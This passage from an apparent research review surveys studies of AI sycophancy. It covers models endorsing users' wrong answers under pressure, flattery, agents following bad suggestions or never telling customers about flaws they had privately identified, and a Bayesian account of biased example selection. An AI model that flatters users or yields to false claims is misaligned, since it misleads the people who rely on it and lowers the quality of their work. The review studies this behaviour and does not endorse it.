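Puzzles with a higher min_k were also bigger, with up to seven houses and 33 clues, so some of this rise may come from size. Deep questions are also usually harder to answer, as well as harder to check. The systems of equations help separate these two difficulties, because solving eight equations with eight unknowns is laborious, but substituting a wrong solution into one equation is usually enough to show that it is wrong. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna solved none of the systems on its first attempt.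 Yet it ended up endorsing the user's wrong solution in only 1.2% of conversations, which suggests that an easy check protects a model even when it hasn't solved the problem itself.

That figure understates how often GPT-5.6 Luna gave way, because in 27.6% of those conversations the model endorsed the wrong solution at some point and later withdrew the endorsement. Across all tasks and models, counting endorsements at any turn raises the rate from 13.2% to 16.5%. On questions with a correct answer, only 23% of withdrawals restored it. In the other cases, the model named a different answer or took no position. A user who stopped after the first objection could leave with an endorsement that the model would have withdrawn two messages later.

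### Flips and deference

Yang and colleagues wanted to distinguish a model flipping on a puzzle it could solve from one deferring on a puzzle it could not. They checked the model's first answers to the same question, before any pressure, in the other 12 versions of the conversation. They counted the puzzle as one the model could solve if at least 80% of those answers were right, and as one it could not if at most 20% were. They left out everything in between.

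The models gave way in 3.5% of conversations (11 of 310) about deep puzzles they could solve, and in 35.5% (114 of 321) about those they could not. Claude Sonnet 5 gave way in 1 of 80 conversations about puzzles it could solve and in 13 of 24 about those it could not. Counting only concessions would have grouped both kinds together as the same failure.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, approach the same distinction through uncertainty. They asked seven models multiple-choice questions in medicine, economics and business, up to 100 times each, and measured how much the answers varied:

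H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of runs in which the model chose option a. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer, 1 if it splits evenly between two options and 2 if it splits evenly among four. The researchers then let the model choose from four options, proposed a fifth that was always wrong, and told it to decide between its original answer and the new one.

Models switched more often on questions they were uncertain about. Depending on the subject, the average switching rate was 10.1% to 29.0% when H was 0, and 29.9% to 39.6% when it was higher. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B in economics, where the model switched on 7.0% of the questions it was certain about and 77.2% of the others. Models also switched more often when they found the suggestion plausible, judging by how often they had picked it earlier.

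This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' view that much apparent sycophancy happens where the model has no firm answer. But Guo and colleagues found that models that were certain of their answers yielded far more often than the 3.5% rate of flips would suggest. One likely reason is their measure of certainty, since a model can give the same wrong answer 100 times, and they counted every switch, whether or not the original answer was right. A model also has better reason to reconsider when it is given a new option than when a user objects. Finally, Guo and colleagues' models had to reply with a single letter, while those in the puzzle study could write out an explanation, and the ones that resisted often quoted the clue that contradicted the user.

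Guo and colleagues call switching at H = 0 "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to preference training. They did not test the models' base versions, so their experiment can't confirm that cause.

### What reasoning changes

If models defer because they cannot check a claim, letting them reason for longer should help. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 100% of the deep puzzles on the first turn, up from 69.9%, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98.1%, up from 24.4%. The rate at which they endorsed wrong answers to these puzzles fell to zero, from 19.2% for Sonnet and 12.5% for Luna. Neither model ended any of its conversations about puzzles or sets of equations (548 for Sonnet and 648 for Luna) by endorsing the wrong answer.

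Claude Sonnet 5's results lack some of the hardest cases because some of its replies to 14 questions, mostly the largest puzzles and systems, exceeded the limit of 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). When Yang and colleagues compared only conversations observed in both settings, Claude Sonnet 5's rate on deep puzzles fell by 7.8 points instead of 19.2. The result also covers only two models.

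Reasoning helped much less when there was no correct answer to verify. GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed the user's personal choice in 91.0% of conversations without reasoning and 89.6% with it. But Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, so reasoning may make some models less likely to give way even when there is no correct answer.

Earlier models benefited less consistently. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models questions that already included the user's wrong suggestion, and asked them to answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The table shows how often a model gave the suggested answer to a question it had got right without the suggestion.

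| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% |

Five models gave way less often when they reasoned, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave way twice as often. When a model did follow the user's suggestion, its reasoning sometimes contained calculation errors, invented facts or one-sided arguments that led to the user's answer. Such a reply may be harder to catch than a plain concession because it looks like independent work. The timing of the user's answer may also matter. These models saw it before they started reasoning, while those in the puzzle study first solved the problem alone and had their own solution in the conversation when the user objected.

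Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five models that reason about images and found no consistent link between the length of the reasoning and how often a model yielded. They then took answers on which the model had yielded to every kind of pressure, and replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had produced when nobody objected. With the user's pressure still in place, 79.2% of the answers to mathematical problems became correct again, compared with only 31.4% of the answers to yes-or-no questions about pathology images. Good reasoning therefore seems to protect answers that depend on a derivation much more than judgments about what a picture shows.

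Researchers disagree about whether a model's reasoning and its answer give way together. Islam and colleagues found that they nearly always did, and that the rates at which the two gave way differed by about one percentage point on average. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that under eight turns of pressure, strong reasoning models most often failed by giving a wrong final answer after reasoning that stayed correct throughout. More reasoning would not help in such cases, since the model has already reached the right conclusion before giving a different answer.

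### Repetition, wording and authority

In the study by Yang and colleagues, plain repetition led to endorsement in 15.0% of conversations, compared with 12.9% when the user added a fallacious argument and 13.2% when the user added an emotion. No single argument or emotional appeal did much better than repetition alone. Their rates ranged from 9.1% when the user said that disagreeing meant not caring to 17.4% when the user claimed that everyone else agreed.

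Most models that withstood the first objection also withstood the rest, so repetition mattered less than one might expect. Of the concessions that lasted to the end, 84.0% began at the first objection, 9.3% at the second and 6.6% at the third.

A change in the user's mood could make a model take back a concession. When the user went from joyful to worried, Claude Sonnet 5's endorsement of the user's personal choice dropped from 85% to 30% within one turn. When the user had been hopeless from the start, endorsement was still 72% at the same point.

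Islam and colleagues found that how often models gave way depended a good deal on the form of pressure. When the wrong answer came in the same message as the question, the five models gave way most often if it was simply stated as fact, 57.9% of the time on average. They gave way 45.1% of the time to an appeal to authority, 39.8% to an appeal to what other people think, and about 24% to an expression of the user's own conviction. The researchers then reworded each kind of pressure to check whether the exact phrasing was responsible. The flat statement and the appeal to authority still ranked first and second, but the order of the weaker kinds became uncertain.

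The two teams disagree largely because they compared different things. Yang and colleagues kept the same firm assertion in every version and put an argument in front of it, so they measured what the argument added. Islam and colleagues replaced one form of pressure with another. Since the barest form was the most effective in the second test, both studies suggest that a user needs no argument to change a model's answer. An assertion seems to have more effect than an expression of doubt. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, while explicit false claims changed 15–34%.

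The much higher rates in the image study probably have another cause. Islam and colleagues kept any question that a model had answered correctly once, and the models gave way most often on the pathology questions, which had two possible answers. The models got between 79 and 99 of these 150 questions right, and guessing would have produced about 75. Many of the correct answers they later abandoned were therefore probably lucky guesses, and Yang and colleagues would not have counted those changes as flips.

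Findings about authority differ for similar reasons. Feng and colleagues compared "I think the answer might be" with a suggestion from a Stanford professor. GPT-3.5 without reasoning gave up 77.3% of its correct answers when the professor suggested another, compared with 32.1% when the user tentatively did. Guo and colleagues also found that models were generally more likely to switch when an attending physician or a panel of senior economists backed the new option. But when the user in the puzzle study claimed twenty years of expertise, the endorsement rate was 15.9%, barely above the 15.0% for plain repetition. That user was already "pretty sure" without the credentials, so the credentials had less to add. Models may also give less weight to a user's claim about themselves than to a report of what an outside expert said.

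All these experiments use scripted pressure, while a real user reacts to what the model says. *FIGS* (2026) tries to address this with a simulated user that adapts its pressure during the conversation, and it scores unwarranted agreement separately from empathy. It criticizes earlier fixed scripts, including the one in the benchmark SycEval, because they can count a justified change of mind as giving in.

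### Memory and long conversations

People also return to the same assistant, which may keep a record of them. Yang and colleagues gave their models no instructions, memory or earlier conversation, so their results don't show what effect such a record might have. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 American students to use a chatbot for two weeks, during which they sent it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from an online forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person was in the wrong.

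The rate without context ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Jain and colleagues then repeated the questions with three kinds of context: a student's actual conversations, a short memory profile based on them, and unrelated conversations of the same length that another AI had generated. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Unrelated conversations | Student's conversations | Memory profile |
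|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no reported increase | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +15 | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | no reported increase | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction had more influence than the information. How well a model could guess the student's personality had no significant effect, which fits that suspicion. Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so part of the effect may come from length alone. Llama 4 Scout's figures are less reliable than the others because it produced gibberish in many of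 the longer contexts, which the researchers had to exclude.

The students' political views had a narrower effect. On ten topics, such as taxes and immigration, the students compared policy explanations the model wrote with and without their conversations as context. The context brought the explanations closer to the students' views, by up to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model could infer those views from the conversations.

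These results can be reconciled with the puzzle study. Advice on a personal conflict has no answer to look up, and models without any context already endorsed the user most when giving it. Jain and colleagues did not test whether a memory profile would also make a model abandon a correct fact or puzzle solution. They also could not test the memory systems in commercial assistants, whose workings are not public.

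### Inside the network

Behaviour alone can't reveal whether a model that gives way and a model that flatters are doing the same thing internally. To investigate this, researchers look at a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes at each of its layers as it processes text. A common method starts by averaging these numbers over two sets of responses:

w = average activation when the behaviour occurs − average activation when it does not

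The result, w, is a direction in the space of possible activations. The two sets are linearly separable if a response's position along such a direction is enough to tell which set it belongs to.

Separability means that a weighted sum of the activations can tell the cases apart. This is a modest finding, because activations contain thousands of numbers, and a flat boundary in n dimensions can split almost any n + 1 points into any two groups. Researchers must therefore test the direction on responses they did not use to find it. Even then, the direction might track something that merely accompanies the behaviour, such as the topic or the wording of the prompt, and the model might not use the information when it writes its answer.

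Two kinds of intervention test whether the direction w plays a causal role in the behaviour. Steering adds a multiple of w to the activations while the model is responding, to test whether the direction can produce the behaviour. Removal deletes the part of the activations that lies along w, to test whether the behaviour depends on it.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for the directions of three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the model could answer correctly when asked neutrally. In a typical example, the user says that 18 − 12 is 5. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement had almost the same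 direction, with a similarity of 0.99, but by layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. Praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

Steering supported the separation between these behaviours. Pushing the model along the direction for agreement with false claims changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average, and changed genuine agreement and praise by about 1 point at most. The separation was less clear in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed praise by 38.8 points but also changed another behaviour by 7.9. Results were mixed in a harder test that put Qwen3-30B under several turns of pressure. Steering along the direction for false agreement made the model give in earlier, while steering along the one for genuine agreement barely did, but both had similar effects on how often it changed its position.

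This is fairly good evidence that agreement and praise can vary independently, so a model that stops endorsing false claims may still flatter users. The split between the two kinds of agreement is harder to interpret because they differ by definition in whether the user is right, so the directions may partly represent the truth of the claim. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

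The internal representation of sycophancy also varies between models. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving way on facts with giving way on opinions. In Gemma 3 12B, the steering directions for the two behaviours were closely aligned, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, and a classifier trained on one behaviour detected the other almost as well. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity was −0.11, and the classifiers transferred poorly. The researchers controlled for length, topic and phrasing, but warn that their sets of examples may still differ in other ways.

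Other studies have looked at when the change occurs. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), researchers ran a model on a question with and without the user's opinion, then copied a late layer's activations from one run into the other. They did this in one direction to suppress sycophantic answers and in the other to induce them, which is a more direct test of causation than a classifier can provide. Feng and colleagues followed three small models through their written reasoning. The models already leaned toward the suggested answer before they wrote the first word, but the lean could strengthen or reverse as they reasoned.

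In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) propose three modes of sycophancy: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They put Gemma 2 9B in 948 situations involving social pressure and instructed it to adopt either a personality that matched one of the modes or a neutral one. From layer 14 onward, a linear classifier identified the mode from the model's activations with 100% accuracy. An AI judge that saw only the text chose the right condition 57.8% of the time and recognised only 18.7% of the conflict-avoiding replies.

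The perfect score is less surprising given that each mode had its own written instructions, and the activations could easily retain traces of them. The researchers therefore repeated the test without personality instructions, using situations designed to bring out each mode, and the classifier still scored 96.7% at layer 18. But those situations also differed in wording, and the researchers acknowledge that the classifier may be picking up regularities in the text.

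Adding the directions for approval-seeking to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift, compared with 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. But removing the directions from a sycophantic run changed the model's output less than 7% as much as wiping out the whole layer did. The directions can therefore help produce the behaviour, but the model can also produce it in other ways, so removing the directions would do little to prevent it.

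With neutral instructions, the model's activations were closest to the conflict-avoiding mode 85% of the time, while its text most often resembled the approval-seeking one. Jain, Yost and Abdullah interpret this as challenging the view that preference training makes models seek approval. That conclusion depends heavily on the names of the modes, which come from a theory of human personality. The measurements, taken from a single model, show that its activations under neutral instructions resemble those under one set of instructions more than another, but not that it has any wish to avoid conflict.

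## Effects on the quality of work and on productivity

A sycophantic model harms work only through what users do with its answers. If an assistant confirms a mistaken premise, for example, the user may spend time on a plan that can't succeed or hand over a wrong result. The damage depends on how often users start out wrong, whether they act on the confirmation, and how soon they discover the mistake. Researchers have measured parts of this process, mostly with students, online volunteers and simulated users.

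### Accuracy when users make suggestions

In 2024, alongside the forecasting task described earlier, Sicilia and colleagues gave three models 3,900 difficult questions on logic, science and the humanities, with and without a suggested answer. The table shows how the suggestions changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | No suggestions right | A quarter right | Three quarters right | All right |
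|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −16.4 | −6.3 | +11.9 | +19.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −19.7 | −6.6 | +17.7 | +30.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | −6.8 | +2.3 | +20.7 | +30.1 |

The researchers asked each question once with a right suggestion and once with a wrong one, then mixed the answers in different proportions. The change for any mixture is therefore roughly a weighted average of the two extremes, and suggestions stop lowering accuracy at

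break-even share of right suggestions = loss when all are wrong ÷ (loss when all are wrong + gain when all are right)

The break-even point is about 45% for Llama, 40% for Gemma and 19% for Mixtral. On the forecasting task, where the models were easier to sway, it is between 48% and 59% for the four models tested.

Sycophancy can still make a model less useful when its overall accuracy stays the same. Sicilia and colleagues point out that the gains in accuracy come from cases in which the user already had the right answer. An engineer who correctly diagnoses a fault and hears the diagnosis repeated gains some reassurance but no new information. The losses occur when the user is wrong and most needs help.

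Readers may also struggle to tell when a model's explanation follows a wrong suggestion from the user. Sicilia and colleagues asked people how likely a model's written explanation was to change their minds. Explanations written after a wrong suggestion were about as convincing as those written without one, and only 1.5% of explanations mentioned a suggestion from the user.

The models in that study are now old. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, ran a similar test on five recent models using Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. They added one sentence that pointed toward a wrong line of thought without stating a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 3.3 to 7.2 percentage points, a smaller loss than most of those above, though the hint was also weaker. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports only a weak correlation between how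 well a model reasons and how well it resists a wrong suggestion, so better reasoning does not reliably solve the problem.

### Students debugging with an agreeable chatbot

The most direct evidence that people act on a sycophantic model's less accurate answers, and do worse work as a result, comes from *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to each debug two short programs, one that trained a model to predict people's income and one that trained a model to predict the quality of wine. They had planted four conceptual errors in each program, such as failing to correct for badly unbalanced data.

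Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other, with the order and pairing balanced across students. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model, which had the solutions, listed the misconceptions in each student message, and both chatbots received this list. The less sycophantic chatbot tended to correct the misconceptions without being told to. The sycophantic chatbot had additional instructions to be sycophantic.

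Before they started, the students wrote down their guesses about what was wrong. They then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the program with the chatbot's help. Bo and colleagues scored the result on fresh data using F1, a measure that rewards a classifier both for finding the cases it is looking for and for avoiding false alarms:

relative improvement = (student's F1 − starting F1) ÷ (F1 with every error fixed − starting F1)

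On average, students achieved 49.29% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.78% with the sycophantic one, a significant difference (p = .003). The 4.78% average was not significantly above zero, and scores with the sycophantic chatbot varied so widely that some students must have made their program worse.

Students' questions contained misconceptions about equally often with both chatbots, and students relied on the advice about equally often, but the advice itself differed. Two of the researchers coded each stretch of work, classing it as over-reliance when a student asked a question based on a misconception, received confirmation and acted on it inappropriately. Over-reliance took up 47.4% of working time with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the other. Because the sessions had a fixed length, the effect was a worse program rather than extra hours.

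One student lost time after asking a sycophantic chatbot about a problem that the student's program did not have. The chatbot agreed that the problem existed and supplied irrelevant code. The code failed to run, and the student spent several more exchanges trying to fix it. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

Correction did not always help either. A different student told the less sycophantic chatbot that a program was not overfitting (learning the training data too closely to handle new data). When the chatbot said that it was, the student dismissed the correction, left the code unchanged, and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because of the disagreement.

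Bo and colleagues measured what the students had learned by having them rate 12 statements about each program before and after the chat, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The less sycophantic chatbot moved their confidence toward the right answers, while the sycophantic one did not. This shift was strongest where students had started out wrong. But the number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the two chatbots, so sycophancy seems to have affected how firmly the students held their beliefs more than which beliefs they held. The effect on confidence was smaller among students who used AI often.

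According to the study's summary, 71% of the students (17 of 24) did not notice the sycophancy. Only 12 of these saw no difference between the chatbots, while the other five noticed one in tone, formatting or depth of explanation. The students did not rate either chatbot significantly more helpful, reliable or enjoyable, but they felt that their program had improved more with the less sycophantic one. Some who noticed a difference thought their own questions had caused it, and a worker who draws that conclusion has little reason to distrust the assistant.

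The effect would probably not be the same size in ordinary work. The sample was small, and the researchers built the chatbots to differ as much as possible when a user was mistaken. Few real assistants have an answer key for identifying a user's misconceptions. The researchers also told students to lead with their own guesses, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more errors to endorse than an open question would have. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot was worse than no help.

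### Writing and decisions

Two larger experiments found much less harm. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 198 people drafted two emails, one complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours, then revised them with feedback from one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was told to put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic.

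On a test in which a simulated user kept defending a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the ordinary one with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%. But the emails people revised with the versions' feedback improved by similar amounts, between 0.24 and 0.34 points on a scale of 0 to 5, and their final quality did not differ significantly. The confidence intervals are consistent with a difference of at most about 0.2 points between the ordinary version and any other. Accuracy-first feedback led people to add about 15 words to an email, compared with 7 after mildly sycophantic feedback, without a detectable gain in quality.

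The email study suggests that feedback sycophancy does little harm on short, familiar tasks, although it relied on an AI grader, which could have missed differences that a human reader would care about. Someone writing a complaint about headphones has few chances to be badly mistaken, and even a flattering assistant can suggest a clearer sentence. But the students debugging code had false beliefs that determined what they did next.

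The evidence closest to management decisions comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Conlon and Schwardmann gave each of 1,510 American adults ten decisions from a set of 30, which included ordering stock under uncertain demand, dividing a budget and forecasting a company's earnings. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without a chatbot, after chatting for a few minutes with one designed to resemble ordinary consumer products, or after chatting with a more sycophantic version.

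Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet on tasks with a right answer, such as the budget and the earnings forecast, participants who had used it made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those who decided alone, a modest but statistically significant gain. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the chatbot's useful information outweighed its bias toward agreement.

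The more sycophantic version of the chatbot reduced errors less than the other version and increased people's certainty more, though the difference in errors was not significant in every analysis. That combination could be harmful at work, because people who feel sure of a decision are less likely to have someone check it. The experiment did not test whether certainty had this effect, and its participants were online volunteers making decisions for small rewards rather than managers accountable for the results.

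This is the best available evidence against the view that a sycophantic assistant is worse than none. It doesn't conflict with the debugging study, because the sycophantic chatbot in that study endorsed misconceptions far more consistently than an ordinary assistant would. An assistant that agrees too much can still be worth using, though a less agreeable one would be more useful.

### Agents that build on a mistake

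Many people now hand whole tasks to agents, which are models that work in many steps using tools such as a code editor or a booking system. An agent that accepts a false premise can write code, create files or change a customer's account based on it. But an agent can also discover the mistake by running tests, which a chatbot limited to conversation cannot do.

Wu and colleagues measured the balance between these two effects on five sets of agent tasks. They added a confident but wrong suggestion to each task, such as "I think the issue is in" followed by the wrong part of the program. The suggestion was not an order, and the task was still solvable. The table shows the percentage scores of three of the five models without and with the wrong suggestion.

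| Task | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 79.8 → 71.4 | 90.0 → 75.5 | 80.5 → 64.0 |
| Longer programming jobs (SWE-bench Pro) | 61.5 → 63.0 | 71.0 → 59.5 | 57.5 → 48.0 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 67.4 → 53.9 | 67.9 → 61.7 | 76.5 → 58.0 |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 91.4 → 67.2 | 89.2 → 79.2 | 89.1 → 68.8 |
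| Research with several tools (MCP-Atlas) | 66.9 → 55.0 | 80.0 → 75.2 | 77.8 → 61.8 |

Scores fell in all but one of these cases. The largest relative drop was 46.7%, for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro on command-line work. Because every task came with bad advice, the results indicate how much a user's mistake lowers scores, but not how often users make such mistakes.

The agents took about as many steps with the bad suggestion as without it, so a user watching an agent work would have seen no delay to warn them. On the bug fixes that failed, the Gemini agents usually began following the advice early in the run. When agents followed bad advice, they accepted it without examining it in 53.5% to 89.3% of cases, depending on the model.

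Software tests limited the damage. When Wu and colleagues instructed agents always to follow the wrong suggestion, the agents still fixed 50.2% to 60.6% of the bugs, because failing tests revealed that the suggestion did not work. Customer service has no such test. There, the Gemini models' private reasoning usually identified the customer's idea as wrong, but in 23.0% to 33.8% of those conversations the model never told the customer.

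Agents can also waste effort by complying with a user's requests for too long. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, studied refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does. They gave 60 small, clean Java programs to coding agents running five models. A simulated user then asked for more refactoring ten times in a row without saying what to change.

Most of the measurable improvement in quality came in the first round. The agents still left the code untouched in only 454 of 3,000 rounds (about 15%). Before an agent first stopped, its additions, deletions and edits could total up to 31 times the length of the original program. Some agents resumed editing after declaring the work finished. On a real project, a colleague might have to review all those changes.

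Jiang and colleagues designed this user as a worst case. An agent that edits code on request is following instructions, but the editing becomes sycophantic when a good engineer would have said that the program needed no more work. The agents had reason to say so after the first round, and a beginner who can't read the code would depend on them to say it.

A model that accepts unfounded criticism can undo work that was already correct. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely told agents that their finished work had caused a later fault, which the agents had no means of investigating. Across 14 models, the agents damaged the work in 12.5% to 60.1% of runs. Some of the accusations imitated an attack, so everyday complaints would probably do less harm.

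Sycophancy could also weaken the checks meant to catch such damage. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested models that inspect code for signs of poor design. Leading questions changed their verdicts in up to 72% of cases, although the code was the same. A programmer who asks an assistant to confirm that some code is fine may therefore learn little from the answer.

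### Evidence from workplaces

There is less evidence from medicine, and most of it concerns what models say. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which sycophantic models generated more false medical information when they deferred to users. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm also made more mistakes on medical questions. Neither finding shows whether a doctor would have acted on the answers or treated a patient differently because of them.

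No known field study isolates the effect of sycophancy on productivity. Such a study would assign comparable workers AI assistants that differ only in how readily they agree, then evaluate the finished work and measure the time spent correcting it. Existing workplace studies usually compare people with and without an AI assistant.

The best-known example is a study of customer service by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025). According to Brookings, it found that AI assistance raised productivity by 15%, and by up to 30% for less experienced workers. These net figures already include any time workers lost because the assistant agreed with them too readily. They are good evidence that AI can help with routine work, but they can't show whether a less agreeable assistant would have helped more.

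Beginners may have the most to gain from good advice and the least ability to recognise bad advice. This could explain both the larger gain for inexperienced workers in customer service and the poor results of novices who used a sycophantic chatbot in the debugging study. Many customer service questions are also routine and have established answers, so a worker's false premise is less likely to affect the answer.

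### How a time saving can disappear

A simple calculation shows how sycophancy could reduce a gain from AI or reverse it. The numbers are invented. Suppose an assistant saves a worker 25 hours over 100 tasks, before counting any mistakes. Twenty of the tasks start from a false premise, and each one that the assistant fails to correct costs the worker 1.5 hours. Then

net hours saved = 25 − 20 × (share of false premises not corrected) × 1.5

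If the assistant corrects 70% of the 20 false premises, the six left uncorrected waste 9 hours, and the worker still saves 16 hours overall. If it corrects only 10%, the 18 left uncorrected waste 27 hours, and the worker loses 2 hours overall. The worker breaks even when the assistant corrects one false premise in six.

Both assistants look equally fast on the other 80 tasks. A manager who timed only the worker's first drafts would see the 25 hours saved and miss the repairs, especially if another department made them.

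The loss of 2 hours depends on the assumption that the worker would have avoided these mistakes without AI, but people also pursue false premises on their own. If this worker would have lost 1.5 hours on each of the 20 tasks anyway, even the more sycophantic assistant saves 28 hours, the original 25 plus 3 from correcting two of the premises. The better assistant saves 46. Under either assumption, the worker loses 18 hours to sycophancy by using the more sycophantic assistant instead of the better one. This loss can be large even when both assistants are better than none.

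### When following the user is right or cheap

The calculation also leaves out the extra work that disagreement creates. Workers often know things that an assistant doesn't, such as what a client has already rejected or why a company does something in an odd way. If the assistant questions a request based on this knowledge, the worker has to explain it. On matters of preference, such as the tone of a report, the assistant's job is usually to follow the user.

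Agreeing with a mistaken premise also wastes little time when the mistake will soon come to light. If a programmer's wrong guess fails a test within 15 minutes, each uncorrected premise in the example wastes 15 minutes instead of an hour and a half. The worker then loses only 3 hours more with the more sycophantic assistant than with the better one. If each groundless objection also takes 15 minutes to deal with, the better assistant would cancel out that advantage by raising 12 of them across the 80 tasks that started from a sound premise.

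At the original figure of 1.5 hours lost per mistake, it would take 72 groundless objections to cancel the advantage. The case for an assistant that challenges its user is therefore strongest when mistakes do a lot of damage and are slow to appear, as with a flawed study design or a wrong assumption in a budget, and weakest for an email that the worker will reread before sending.

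## Effects on discovery and creative work

A test may soon expose a programmer's wrong guess, but someone exploring a new question often depends on an assistant for the evidence itself. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tests part of the Brookings claim that sycophancy can stifle innovation. It examines an assistant that gives no false information but chooses examples to suit what the user already believes.

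### How true examples can mislead

Batista and Griffiths begin with a person who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. After seeing some initial data d₀, this person gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). The person then settles on one hypothesis, h*, choosing each with its own probability, and describes it to a chatbot. The chatbot supplies a new example, d₁, and the person updates:

new p(h) = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) ÷ p(d₁)

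Here p(d₁) is the probability of the example averaged over all the hypotheses.

An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and draws its example from the real process. After n examples, the score of each hypothesis on a log scale is

log p(h | d₀) + log p(d₁ | h) + … + log p(dₙ | h)

As n grows, the starting term matters less, and the person comes to favor the hypothesis that best predicts real data. If the true hypothesis is among the candidates, they eventually become certain of it.

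A sycophantic chatbot draws the example from p(d | h*) instead, as if the user's hypothesis were true. The user doesn't know this and updates as before. To find the effect on a population, Batista and Griffiths average the new belief over every hypothesis that users might state and every example they might then receive. Users state each hypothesis as often as its probability implies, so across the population the chatbot produces the example d₁ with probability p(d₁). This gives

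average new p(h) = sum over d₁ of p(d₁) × [p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) ÷ p(d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The two p(d₁) terms cancel and the probabilities p(d₁ | h) add up to one, so the population's average belief is the same as before anyone talked to the chatbot.

Individual users still become surer. Suppose people have seen the numbers 2-4-6 and are considering two rules, "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers". The second rule is the true one, but they give the first a probability of 80%. Under the first rule every sequence goes up by two, while under the second, let us say, only one in ten does. A user who states the first rule will see something like 8-10-12, and their belief in it will rise to

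0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 97.6%

Users who state the second rule receive examples drawn from that rule. Nine in ten of them see a sequence that disproves the first rule, and the rest end up 97.6% sure of the first rule, like the users who stated it. The average belief in the first rule is then 0.8 × 97.6% + 0.2 × 0.1 × 97.6%, which is still 80%, but most users are now nearly certain of a false rule and a minority are certain of the true one. An unbiased chatbot would have shown a disproving sequence to nine in ten of all users, and average belief in the false rule would have dropped to 9.8%.

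The argument assumes that the user treats the examples as a fair sample, and a user who knew how the chatbot chose them would give them less weight. It doesn't require the chatbot to flatter or the user to think wishfully.

### The number game

In an experiment published in 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the sequence 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule and let them propose other sequences to test. They mostly proposed sequences that fitted their own guess, such as 8-10-12, which made it hard to see that the guess was too narrow. Only 6 of the 29 participants got the rule right at their first attempt, although 21 found it eventually.

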